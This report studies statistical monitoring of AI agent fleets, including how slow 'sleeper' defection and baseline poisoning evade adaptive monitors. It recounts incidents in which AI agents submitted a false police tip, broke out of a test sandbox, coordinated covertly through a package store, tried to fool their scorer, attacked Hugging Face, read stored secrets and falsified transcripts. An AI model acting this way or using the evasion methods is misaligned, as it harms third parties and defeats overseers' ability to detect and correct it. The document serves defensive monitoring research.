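Using a calibration set instead of a description of normal behaviour makes the guarantee approximate. The ARL is at least γ only as the calibration set becomes very large, and the normal observations must be independent and come from the same distribution. In simulations, 30 calibration observations were enough for targets of up to 10,000, but 10 were too few for the highest target. Zhou and colleagues did not test a year-long target of about 526,000. That target may need a much larger calibration set, because an unrepresentative set biases every bet in the same way.

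The tests used streams with a known change. In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. In separate tests on bird photographs, the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% and the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. On the reviews, the fastest practical detector used yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. On the photographs, the fastest was a combination of that version and one based on embeddings. A detector with a fixed direction based on a written description of the true change was surprisingly slow on the reviews, which suggests that knowing what may change isn't enough to choose a good direction.

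None of these tests involved covariance. The embedding version estimates the time of the change from a shift in averages and then fits a linear classifier, so it would have almost nothing to learn from the 20-agent example. The operator would have to add the product of each pair of agents' scores as a feature.

In the last test, which is closer to ordinary operations, Zhou and colleagues monitored an AI scribe's drafts of clinical notes and the doctors' edits at the University of California, San Francisco, from 60 days before a model update to 60 days after it. The vendor had disclosed little about the update except its date. All the adaptive versions detected the change faster than the fixed ones. The version with language-model questions also gave a readable explanation. For example, in one stream the share of notes in which the doctor removed unnecessary or redundant content fell from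 91% to 68%. Running that version on up to 250 notes typically cost about $14 in model fees.

Many of the doctors said the update had improved the notes. The monitor had correctly detected a change in the scribe, and a stricter false-alarm target would only have delayed the alarm. The explanation and the doctors' judgement were both needed to establish that the change was harmless.

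## What happens when the agents learn, or adapt to the monitor?

After a model update, an operator can review the change once and set a new baseline. This doesn't work for agents that keep memories and learn from one another, because their normal behaviour never stops changing. The operator must then choose between a fixed baseline, which goes out of date, and an adaptive one, which can gradually absorb a saboteur's behaviour. Helm and colleagues found both weaknesses in simulations that show how each arises.

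### Five agents that keep learning

In the main simulation, five agents built on GPT-4o-mini answer 50 questions. Forty have permanent answers. The other ten, such as questions about the weather, have correct answers that change from time to time. Each agent starts with a fifth of the answers in its own database. It regularly asks another agent five questions and stores the replies. It answers questions by looking up the three most relevant entries in its database.

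When the agents never replaced an answer they already had, their accuracy on the changing questions soon fell to about 20%, no better than chance. When they kept storing new answers and favoured recent ones, they stayed much more accurate, but their behaviour kept shifting. An operator could stop this drift by freezing the agents' memories, but this would make them less useful.

Helm and colleagues summarise the whole system in one number per time step. They place each agent in a perspective space according to its answers to a fixed set of questions. They then measure how much the agents' overall arrangement differs between any two time steps, and place the time steps along a line so that similar ones are close together. A time step's position on this line is its *iso-mirror* value. A covariance monitor is a different method, but it requires the same choice of baseline.

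The control chart raises an alarm when the iso-mirror value is more than k standard deviations from its average over a reference period. The fixed baseline used steps 100 to 300 as that period, while the adaptive baseline used the previous 200 steps. With no adversary present, ordinary learning made the value drift below the fixed chart's lower limit and set off repeated alarms. The adaptive limits shifted as the agents learned, and the value stayed mostly inside them.

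### Fast and slow defection

Helm and colleagues then made one of the agents a *sleeper*, which behaved normally until step 400 and then began giving a planted phrase as its answer. It eventually did so 75% of the time, reaching that rate within 10 steps in one version of the test and after 800 in the other. In the fast version, the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. In the slow version, the chart's limits shifted along with the system, and it raised few alarms. The slow version also did more lasting harm. The honest agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the fast defection and then partly recovered, but the slow defection gradually reduced it to a lower level, where it stayed.

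To estimate how often the chart would raise an alarm, they ran 100 simulations each of no defection, fast defection (now over 100 steps) and slow defection. A simple program replaced the language model to save money. Fast defection produced clear bursts of alarms with limits at two, three and five standard deviations. Slow defection produced fewer at every setting, and at five standard deviations it was nearly indistinguishable from no defection. Tighter limits detect more but also raise more false alarms. On independent, normally distributed data, limits at three standard deviations give a false alarm about every 370 readings, and limits at two give one about every 22.

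The same program allowed tests with up to 100,000 agents. In one test, 100 sleepers, or 0.1% of the fleet, got their phrase into the memories of 57% of the honest agents, each of which had about 1,000 contacts. The adaptive chart raised fewer alarms than in matching runs without sleepers. The chart did better with 50 questions instead of 500. A single sleeper reached every honest agent in those tests, but the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80% in fleets of 1,000 or more.

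The simulated agents were easy to mislead. When an agent found the planted phrase among its stored answers to a question, it repeated the phrase 80% of the time, the same rate seen with the real language model. Agents that checked their sources would probably spread the phrase less.

### Why an adaptive baseline absorbs a change

An adaptive chart that subtracts the average of the last w readings from each new reading has only w readings in which to detect a lasting change. If the monitored number shifts by a fixed amount and stays there, after w readings the average includes the whole shift, so subtracting it cancels the shift. The chance of an alarm then returns exactly to the normal false-alarm rate.

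If the change is gradual, each window contains only a small part of it, but the parts add up. Helm and colleagues prove that sufficiently gradual defection can move the system by any distance below a certain maximum, while the alarm rate stays as close to normal as one likes. Apart from a technical condition on extreme readings, the proof makes four assumptions:

- Normal readings are independent and all come from one distribution.
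- Up to some limit, the expected displacement is roughly proportional to the number of defections.
- The displacement becomes more predictable as the number of sleepers grows.
- Infrequent defection changes the monitored number only slightly from one step to the next.

The maximum distance comes from the limit in the second assumption. The theorem doesn't cover larger displacements, so an operator can't treat the maximum as an upper bound on the harm.

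The proof also needs enough sleepers. To achieve a displacement of δ with probability at least 1 − η, it is enough to have

N ≥ (2σₐ²/δ²) log(2/η)

where σₐ measures how much chance affects one sleeper's influence. With δ equal to σₐ and a probability of 95%, this gives eight sleepers. But the formula gives a sufficient number, and fewer may succeed. In the five-agent simulation, one did.

The first assumption, that all readings come from one distribution, fits the problem poorly because it describes a fleet that doesn't learn, and such a fleet wouldn't need an adaptive baseline. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that neither their simulations nor real systems satisfy it, and say the results extend to some kinds of dependent data. They assume the other three conditions instead of deriving them from how agents behave. The basic weakness depends less on these assumptions, because any detector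 that subtracts a recent average will eventually stop detecting a lasting shift.

### A CUSUM with a moving baseline

A CUSUM has a memory, but with a windowed baseline it shares this weakness. It keeps only the evidence it gathers while the shift is entering the window. For a sudden shift of δ standard deviations and a CUSUM that subtracts an allowance a from each reading, the total peaks on average at roughly

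w(δ − a)²/(2δ)

With a window of 200 and an allowance of 0.5, a sudden shift of one standard deviation could push the total to about 25. A threshold of about 7 gives an ARL of 5,000, so the alarm would come long before the baseline absorbed the shift. If the shift within each window stays below the allowance, the total does not tend to climb.

A covariance monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss even a sudden change. Suppose the operator of the 20-agent fleet keeps re-estimating the strongest direction from the last W readings and projects it out. By the visibility threshold, a new spike of strength ρ starts to show in that baseline after about √(20W)/ρ readings. With W = 200 and ρ = 1, this takes about 63 readings, but Subspace-CUSUM needs 136 on average to raise an alarm. By then the projection would be removing about two thirds of the spike.

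With a baseline of 2,000 readings, the spike would stay out of the baseline for 200 readings, and the alarm would usually sound before then. A spike of strength 0.5 takes 644 readings to detect, so the baseline would have to cover about 5,200 readings, or more than three and a half days at one reading a minute. An adaptive baseline should therefore be much longer than the detection delay for the weakest change that matters.

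### What is proved and what is conjectured

Helm and colleagues state a *learning-security trade-off* as a theorem about two kinds of chart. An adaptive chart tolerates legitimate learning but misses slow defection, while a fixed chart detects slow defection but raises false alarms when agents learn. The proof establishes only the missed defection and the false alarms. It doesn't show that a fixed chart detects every adversary, and no proof could, because a fixed chart misses changes that stay well inside its limits.

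One step of the proof is also too strong. In that step, the chance of a false alarm approaches 1 whenever a legitimate shift exceeds the limits. But if the noise is symmetric and the shift is just past the limit, the chance on a single reading is only about one half. The conclusion still holds because an alarm becomes practically certain over many readings.

The broader claim, that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every adversary, is a conjecture. It is convincing for monitors that use only the agents' behaviour, since no rule can separate learning from defection if both produce the same behaviour. It is less convincing when the operator has other information, such as which of the agents' answers are true.

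In these experiments, the sleepers did not coordinate with one another or adapt to the chart. Helm and colleagues computed the iso-mirror values from the complete recording, so each value depended on later data. A live monitor would have to fix its coordinates using an earlier reference period, and an adversary already active in that period could influence those coordinates.

### Poisoned baselines in network security

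Network engineers faced this problem long before fleets of AI agents existed. *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2014) describes a detector that finds the principal subspace of traffic across all the links in a network and raises an alarm when the part of a reading outside that subspace becomes too large. The method resembles projecting out a fleet's ordinary spikes, and it works because traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together. But if the operator keeps retraining the detector on recent traffic, an attacker can send traffic that changes what the detector treats as normal.

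In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied such poisoning and developed a defence. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), moderate amounts of planted data substantially increased the attacker's chance of evading the original detector but had little effect on a version that used robust statistics. Keeping more principal components did not help.

Robust statistics limit the influence of unusual readings, so they work best while most of the training data is clean. They would probably help less against a lasting change in a fleet, because after one full window every reading in the baseline contains the change and none looks unusual.

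Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived exact bounds for a simpler detector. It uses the average of past readings as a baseline and raises an alarm when a new reading lies further than a set radius from it. The table uses their formulas to show how far the worst possible poisoning moves the baseline, in multiples of the radius.

| Planted readings, as a multiple of the baseline's size | Baseline keeps all readings | Baseline keeps a fixed number | Fixed number, and attacker supplies 5% of readings |
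|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 0.69 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | at most 1.39 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | at most 2.40 | 10 | 0.05 |

If the baseline keeps every reading, each planted one counts for less as the record grows, so the baseline's displacement grows only logarithmically with the number planted. But it then adapts very slowly to legitimate change. If the baseline keeps only a fixed number of readings, the displacement grows in proportion to the number planted. Discarding the old reading most similar to each new one, instead of the oldest, did not make poisoning much harder. In simulations with many measurements in each reading, it made the detector even less secure, which is another reason to pool a fleet's activity into a few features.

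The most useful result is in the last column. If the attacker supplies only a fraction ν of the readings, the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν), however long the poisoning continues. Kloft and Laskov also consider halting the updates as a safeguard when too many normal readings trigger alarms.

The bound on ν assumes that honest agents' readings keep coming from their original distribution and pull the baseline back. In a fleet that learns, honest agents may learn the defectors' behaviour, which would shift their readings too. In this way, 100 sleepers could affect most of a fleet of 100,000. Restricting what agents can learn from one another would therefore protect the baseline as well as the agents.

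*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested neural-network detectors that monitor industrial equipment and retrain on new data. The results suggest that these detectors are more robust to poisoning than those used for malware or images. This may not carry over to AI agents, because physical laws don't constrain their activity. Newer work doesn't always test informed attackers. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detectors and leaves adaptive attackers to future work.

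### How much undetected harm a CUSUM allows

A detection rate means little against an attacker who always stays below the threshold, because that attacker is never detected. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) proposes measuring how far an undetected attacker can push a physical quantity per unit of time, and plotting this against the average time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

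By this measure, CUSUM did better than rules without memory in a water-treatment testbed, on data from a working water facility and in power-grid simulations. If a rule has no memory, an attacker who can forge a sensor's readings can add an error as large as the threshold at every step. Under CUSUM, the average error per step can't stay above the allowance, because the excess would build up until the total crossed the threshold. In one test, attackers had about 40 minutes to make a tank overflow without being detected. CUSUM could prevent the overflow with one false alarm every 170 minutes, while the rule without memory could do so only with very frequent false alarms.

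A better model of normal behaviour also helped. An attacker needed over five minutes to make the water dangerously acidic against the best model, but less than three against two simpler ones. Models that used the correlations between signals also limited attacks on a single signal more tightly, which is encouraging for covariance monitoring. But no model could stop the attacker indefinitely, and an attacker who controlled every sensor and actuator could drive the plant into any state without affecting the detector.

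#### The square-root limit

An attacker on a fleet usually can't forge the whole stream and can only add a signal to a noisy one. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) analyses this case for an adversary who knows the ARL, γ, and chooses the size of the change accordingly. If the change shrinks at least as fast as 1/√γ as γ grows, the detection delay grows in proportion to γ instead of log γ, so the detector is of little use.

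Such a small change also does little harm per reading. If total harm is the size of the shift times the delay, the maximum expected harm grows only as √γ. Their formulas give a maximum of about 0.77√γ, in standard deviations times readings.

For example, suppose a fleet's outgoing traffic has a standard deviation of 40 megabytes a minute, and a CUSUM checks it once a minute with an ARL of 5,000, or about two false alarms a week. An attacker who adds a small, steady amount of traffic could send out at most about 2.2 gigabytes on average before an alarm. If the threshold is raised to allow only one false alarm a year, that limit rises tenfold, to about 22 gigabytes, even though the higher threshold added little delay for a change of known size.

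This calculation favors the operator because it assumes independent, normally distributed readings and a CUSUM tuned to the exact size of the shift. The count also restarts whenever reviewers dismiss an alarm. The limit applies only to slow harm that is proportional to the visible change. It doesn't cover the theft of a password, which takes up only a few bytes, or an attacker who sends 10 gigabytes in one minute and triggers an alarm only after the data has gone.

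*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) finds the same square-root growth for separate readings, including when the adversary adds variance instead of shifting the mean, which is the case closest to a covariance monitor. If the operator knows the spike's direction and the ARL is 5,000, the formulas limit the product of the spike's strength and the delay to about 77. Subspace-CUSUM has to estimate the direction, and in the 20-agent example a spike of strength 0.5 lasts 644 readings before the alarm, for a product of 322. The theorem doesn't cover this detector, and its maximum may be much higher.

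### Ways to limit slow drift

The most direct remedy is to use a fixed baseline alongside the adaptive one. The adaptive chart responds to sudden changes, and the fixed chart measures how far the fleet has moved since the last review. When the fixed chart raises an alarm, reviewers examine what the agents have learned and, if they approve, reset the fixed baseline. If ordinary learning moves the fleet a tenth of the way to the alarm limit each week, reviews will be needed about every ten weeks. That schedule is reasonable, but the method works only if reviewers can tell legitimate learning from defection.

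Test questions with known answers would help operators tell legitimate learning from misbehaviour. In the simulations of Helm and colleagues, the slow defection that the CUSUM chart mostly missed still reduced the honest agents' accuracy. An operator who scored answers to the forty permanent questions might well have noticed the drop, and legitimate learning shouldn't lower those scores. But real misbehaviour may not affect the test answers. An agent that recognises a test can also answer it correctly and misbehave elsewhere, so the questions have to look like ordinary work. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026) studies a formal version of this problem, in which a defender probes a system for a change without letting an adversary notice the probes. Monitoring activations doesn't solve the problem, because models can be trained to alter the activations a monitor reads.

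Several different detectors are harder to evade than one. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a test of randomness to a CUSUM, so that an attacker can no longer keep pushing a sensor's error in one direction. Helm and colleagues suggest running a CUSUM alongside their adaptive chart, because a change gradual enough to escape one may not escape the other. Using two detectors slows detection only slightly, because doubling each one's ARL from 5,000 to offset the extra false alarms lengthens its first-order delay by only 8%. But detectors that all re-estimate their baselines from the same recent data share a weakness, so at least one should use a fixed reference.

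A fixed reference is useful only if it is clean. An operator could record it while people check the agents' work closely, or keep a small control group that does the same kind of work but learns only from verified sources. A change in the workload would then affect both groups, while habits that spread between agents would appear only in the main fleet. The control group seems the most promising way around the trade-off, because it gives the monitor information that the fleet's own stream doesn't contain. Helm and colleagues did not test it, and it would need regular verified updates to stay current.

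An operator can also act on the harm an undetected attack could have done by now. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) proposes this for industrial plants, using a system that estimates how likely a hidden attack would be to push the plant into an unsafe state and warns when that likelihood passes a threshold. For a fleet, the operator could schedule a full review before the possible undetected harm becomes unacceptable. If the agents can read passwords or customer records, even a tiny leak may be unacceptable, and restricting their access would protect better than any review schedule.

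## How much time is there between a change in the fleet and the harm?

The delays so far have mostly been measured in readings. Whether an alarm prevents harm depends on how many hours those readings take and how much time is left to respond.

### The time budget

An alarm is early enough only if

h × EDD + A + C < H

Here h is the interval between readings, EDD is the detection delay in readings, A is the time people take to assess the alarm, C is the time they take to contain the agents, and H is the time from the change-point to the harm.

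In simulation, Subspace-CUSUM had a detection delay of 107 readings with two spikes of strength 1 among 20 measurements. That delay is an hour and 47 minutes at one reading a minute, almost 18 hours at one every ten minutes, and nearly four and a half days at one an hour.

A and C don't depend on the detector, and they can easily make up most of the total time. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, responders took five hours and 34 minutes after an alert to begin stopping the agents. With that response time and one reading a minute, the total is 7 hours and 21 minutes. Halving the response time would save almost three hours, compared with less than an hour from halving the detection time.

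The EDD is an average, so the operator should also allow for slower alarms. H is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on what the agents can reach and how quickly they find it.

### When a single action does the harm

Some harms take only one action. On 18 July 2026, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent in an automated test at Anthropic was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it used the page's form to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

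Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, 83 days after it happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts the tip in one of four categories. The other three are exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link shorteners to evade a tool's limit. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department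 processed.

No detector that accumulates evidence could have stopped the tip, because the harm was done before a second reading. Only a defence that checks an action before it happens can work in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this. If it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

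Longer runs don't guarantee earlier discovery either. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, or 600 to 2,040 readings at one a minute. Anthropic didn't find one of the incidents, which happened in January, until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained it. A second search covered 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A covariance monitor would probably have missed all four incidents, since each run involved a single agent working alone.

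An accumulating detector can still protect later victims if a quick harm reaches many agents one after another. Suppose a planted email sits in a shared mailbox, and every minute five more agents read it and immediately forward one password each. A fleet of 1,200 agents would take four hours to leak all 1,200 passwords. If the alarm comes after 107 minutes and stopping the fleet takes another hour, the attacker gets 835 passwords instead of 1,200.

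### When the behaviour spreads

If agents pass the behaviour on to one another, the number of affected agents may grow exponentially at first. This growth strengthens the spike, but most of the data in the detector's window comes from when fewer agents were affected.

Suppose one agent in a fleet of 1,200 is hijacked, and the affected group doubles every D minutes. Each pair of affected agents has a correlation of 0.05, and the monitor takes one reading a minute. The spike emerges from the noise when about 1,060/√D agents are affected, according to a rough calculation from the visibility threshold that uses the best window for each doubling time. The table assumes that the group keeps doubling until it includes the whole fleet.

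| Doubling time | Time until the spike emerges | Agents affected by then | One hour later | Five and a half hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.4 hours | 340 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 7 hours | 140 | 280 | 1,200 |
| 6 hours | 35 hours | 56 | 63 | 106 |

An actual alarm would come somewhat later than the second column shows, because the running total still has to climb.

Judging by the table, a covariance monitor is most useful when the problem spreads slowly. With a doubling time of six hours, the operator learns of the problem after a day and a half, but even a slow response leaves more than nine tenths of the fleet unaffected. With a doubling time of ten minutes, the whole fleet is affected within 20 minutes of the spike emerging. People couldn't assess an alarm and act on it that quickly, so only an automatic pause would help.

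No public account seems to give a timeline of an outsider hijacking a deployed fleet. The best record of how behaviour spreads between agents comes from the OpenAI incident, in which agents recruited one another.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main sources are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. For the METR investigation, two of its staff members and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

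The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be very persistent, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. No outsider steered them, so this was misalignment, not a hijack.

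#### Notes from May, and two alerts

The agents could reach only a few services, including a shared store of software packages. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in the store, asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.

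On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the store. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the run was using the store as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents kept going, and late on 4 July the volume of their activity brought the store down. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. They took it offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known flaws blocked. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was. The security tests resumed on 7 July.

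#### From message board to attack

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt store. Later that day, agents found a new way to leave notes in it. The first message on what became the main board appeared at about 23:00.

METR counted 53 agents that had posted within three hours and 76 within six. Assuming the growth began with a single agent, the number doubled about every half hour in the first three hours. At the slower pace of the next three hours, doubling would have taken almost six hours. Much of the later growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

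Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents therefore looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. One agent took the lead and handed out hundreds of assignments, which others divided and passed on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this agent. An outsider who could post to such a board might direct a fleet in the same way.

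The agents hoped to learn about the scorer from material on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed online, and it shared them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned private data for the first time. The share of the board's agents involved in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 took part in all. The first command ran on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. Within 13 hours of running code on a single server process, the agents had administrator access to several of the company's clusters.

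At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

#### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system in which a language model sorts and correlates security signals. At that point the company did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

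OpenAI got its own alert at 12:03 on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents took control of a machine in OpenAI's infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. This was nine days after the attack began and 69 days after the first note.

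Containment took much longer than stopping the runs. On the first night, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages. By 23 July, staff reported having shut down every workload using that family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running.

### What a covariance monitor might have done

Suppose OpenAI had run Subspace-CUSUM on pooled features of the fleet, and the monitor had needed 107 readings, counted from the first message on the main board. Suppose also that responders had taken as long as they did on 19 July. The outcome would then have depended on how often the monitor took a reading.

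| Interval between readings | Alarm (UTC) | Responders begin stopping the runs | Most serious outcome by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9 July, 00:47 | 9 July, 06:21 | Agents have reached the internet |
| 10 minutes | 9 July, 16:50 | 9 July, 22:24 | Agents have broken into a customer's system hosted by the cloud company Modal |
| 1 hour | 13 July, 10:00 | 13 July, 15:34 | Agents have taken source code and private data from Hugging Face |

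With one reading a minute, the runs would have stopped about two hours before the break-in at Modal and almost two days before the first data left Hugging Face. With one reading an hour, the alarm would have come nine hours after the agents copied Hugging Face's source code.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the signal strength in this fleet. A delay of 107 readings assumes two spikes of strength 1 that appear at full size with the first message, when the board had one agent.

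The delay could be much longer for a monitor that records one number per agent. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000, with a correlation of 0.05 among those on the board, a spike from the 53 agents of the first three hours would take about 2,960 readings to stand out from the noise, or about two days at one reading a minute. By the morning of 11 July, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and a spike from a group of that size would stand out after about 28 readings.

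The shift towards Hugging Face that morning would probably have been easier to detect than the start of the board, because hundreds of agents turned to the same target within hours. In METR's data, participation climbs quickly at about 06:00. With a window of 50 and one reading a minute, the earliest possible alarm would have been at about 07:00, too late to keep the first data private but nine hours before the first command ran on Hugging Face's servers. If the response had taken five and a half hours, the runs would have stopped at about 12:30.

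#### Plain counts might have been enough

The same activity also changed simple averages. The relevant part of the store held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, including about 1.2 million from the message board. After a first look at the rest, METR's impression is that less than 5% came from ordinary use. If so, the agents had created more than 20 times as many entries as ordinary work required.

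A CUSUM on the number of new entries per minute would probably have detected a rise of that size within minutes, without estimating any directions. The volume of activity had already brought the store down once, on 4 July. Covariance would have been more useful if the agents had exchanged only a few messages or kept their total activity normal while they coordinated.

Counting instances of unauthorised communication would also have missed some of the change. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A monitor has to classify what the agents write to detect this.

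#### What would have made the stream hard to read

The new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July would have changed the stream for a legitimate reason. Agents that start together are likely to go through the same stages at the same time, which raises their correlation even if they never communicate. An alarm on either day would have had an obvious innocent explanation, just as the attack was taking shape. METR also describes waves of resets that hit many agents' containers at once, which would have been another source of correlation.

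There was little time to record a baseline either. The first runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 on 7 July, 26 hours before the main board. One reading a minute would give about 1,560 readings in that time, which would be enough for 20 pooled features but not for a stream with a separate value for each of thousands of agents.

If OpenAI had used an older baseline, from June for example, it would have counted coordination as normal behaviour. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May, and a board was available during part of the research model's training. A baseline without coordination would have had to come from April or earlier, from older models that behaved differently.

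The monitor would also have needed data that the agents couldn't alter. METR found that about 7% of the agents in its dataset had falsified some of the tool calls in their transcripts, though only in small tests. Counts taken by the network or the package store would have avoided this kind of falsification. But the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so they might soon have gained access to a monitor inside the same infrastructure.

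### Alerts that led to no halt

The strongest reason to doubt that a covariance alarm would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face is that OpenAI already had better alarms. An alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack. Responders found the run responsible and knew that its agents were using the store as a message board, but the alert did not lead to a halt. A Subspace-CUSUM alarm would have shown only that some features of the fleet had begun to rise and fall together, so it probably would not have led to a halt either.

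Detection used very little of the time budget. The time was lost in A, the assessment, where the responders seem to have treated the activity as a side effect of a test that was meant to involve hacking. A monitor that raised a false alarm twice a week would have made that interpretation more tempting.

The response on 5 July was much more forceful, but it dealt with the store, not the agents' reason for misusing it. The runs resumed with the impossible tasks still in the test and with a model that had learned to look for unintended tools. Agents were back on the internet within about three hours of the first runs in METR's data. For a misaligned fleet, C therefore has to include the time it takes to remove the cause, or at least to keep the agents stopped until someone finds it.

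A fleet monitor might have helped by showing that the behaviour continued. On 27 June and again on 5 July, responders judged a single event. If the monitor's running total had climbed through June, fallen when the store went offline and climbed again on 8 July, that would have been evidence that the repair had failed. This use is speculative, but more realistic than expecting the first alarm to stop a run.

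### Shortening the response

Hugging Face's experience suggests that AI can shorten the assessment. Its staff used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days. They first tried commercial models, which refused to process real attack commands, so they switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. Hugging Face advises others to have one ready before an incident. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

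OpenAI has changed both its monitoring and its rules for acting on an alarm:

- Language models now monitor the reasoning and actions of frontier models during reinforcement learning and evaluations, as well as in internal coding work. The goal is to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.
- Staff should receive a notification within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
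- If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building tools to stop all runs of a given kind at once, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company made this estimate itself, knowing what to look for. An earlier page would matter less than OpenAI's new rule, which lets a run continue after an alert only if responders can show that nothing is wrong. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The rule's effect will depend largely on which alerts it covers. OpenAI is still working out severity levels, but it names unauthorised coordination between agents as one behaviour that may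 require escalation.

If OpenAI meets these targets, assessment takes at most an hour. In the illustration with one reading a minute, people would have decided to pause the runs by 01:47 on 9 July, more than six and a half hours before the break-in at Modal. With one reading every ten minutes, they would have decided more than nine hours after the break-in, because the alarm itself would have come too late.

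A rule that pauses work unless someone shows the alarm is false also makes false alarms more disruptive. A covariance alarm is particularly hard to dismiss in half an hour because it gives so little information about its cause. At an ARL of 5,000, the operator could expect to stop the fleet unnecessarily about twice a week. Raising the ARL to a year would lengthen the delay in the example from 107 minutes to about 140, which seems worthwhile if the stream is stable enough for the ARL to remain accurate.

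An operator could also start with a milder step than a full stop. Cutting off the agents' internet access and shared storage while reviewers read transcripts would have blocked most of what the OpenAI agents did between 8 and 13 July, and agents with legitimate work could have continued offline. If a false alarm restricts access for only an hour, the operator can let the detector take that step automatically, and the budget doesn't include A until people decide what to do next.
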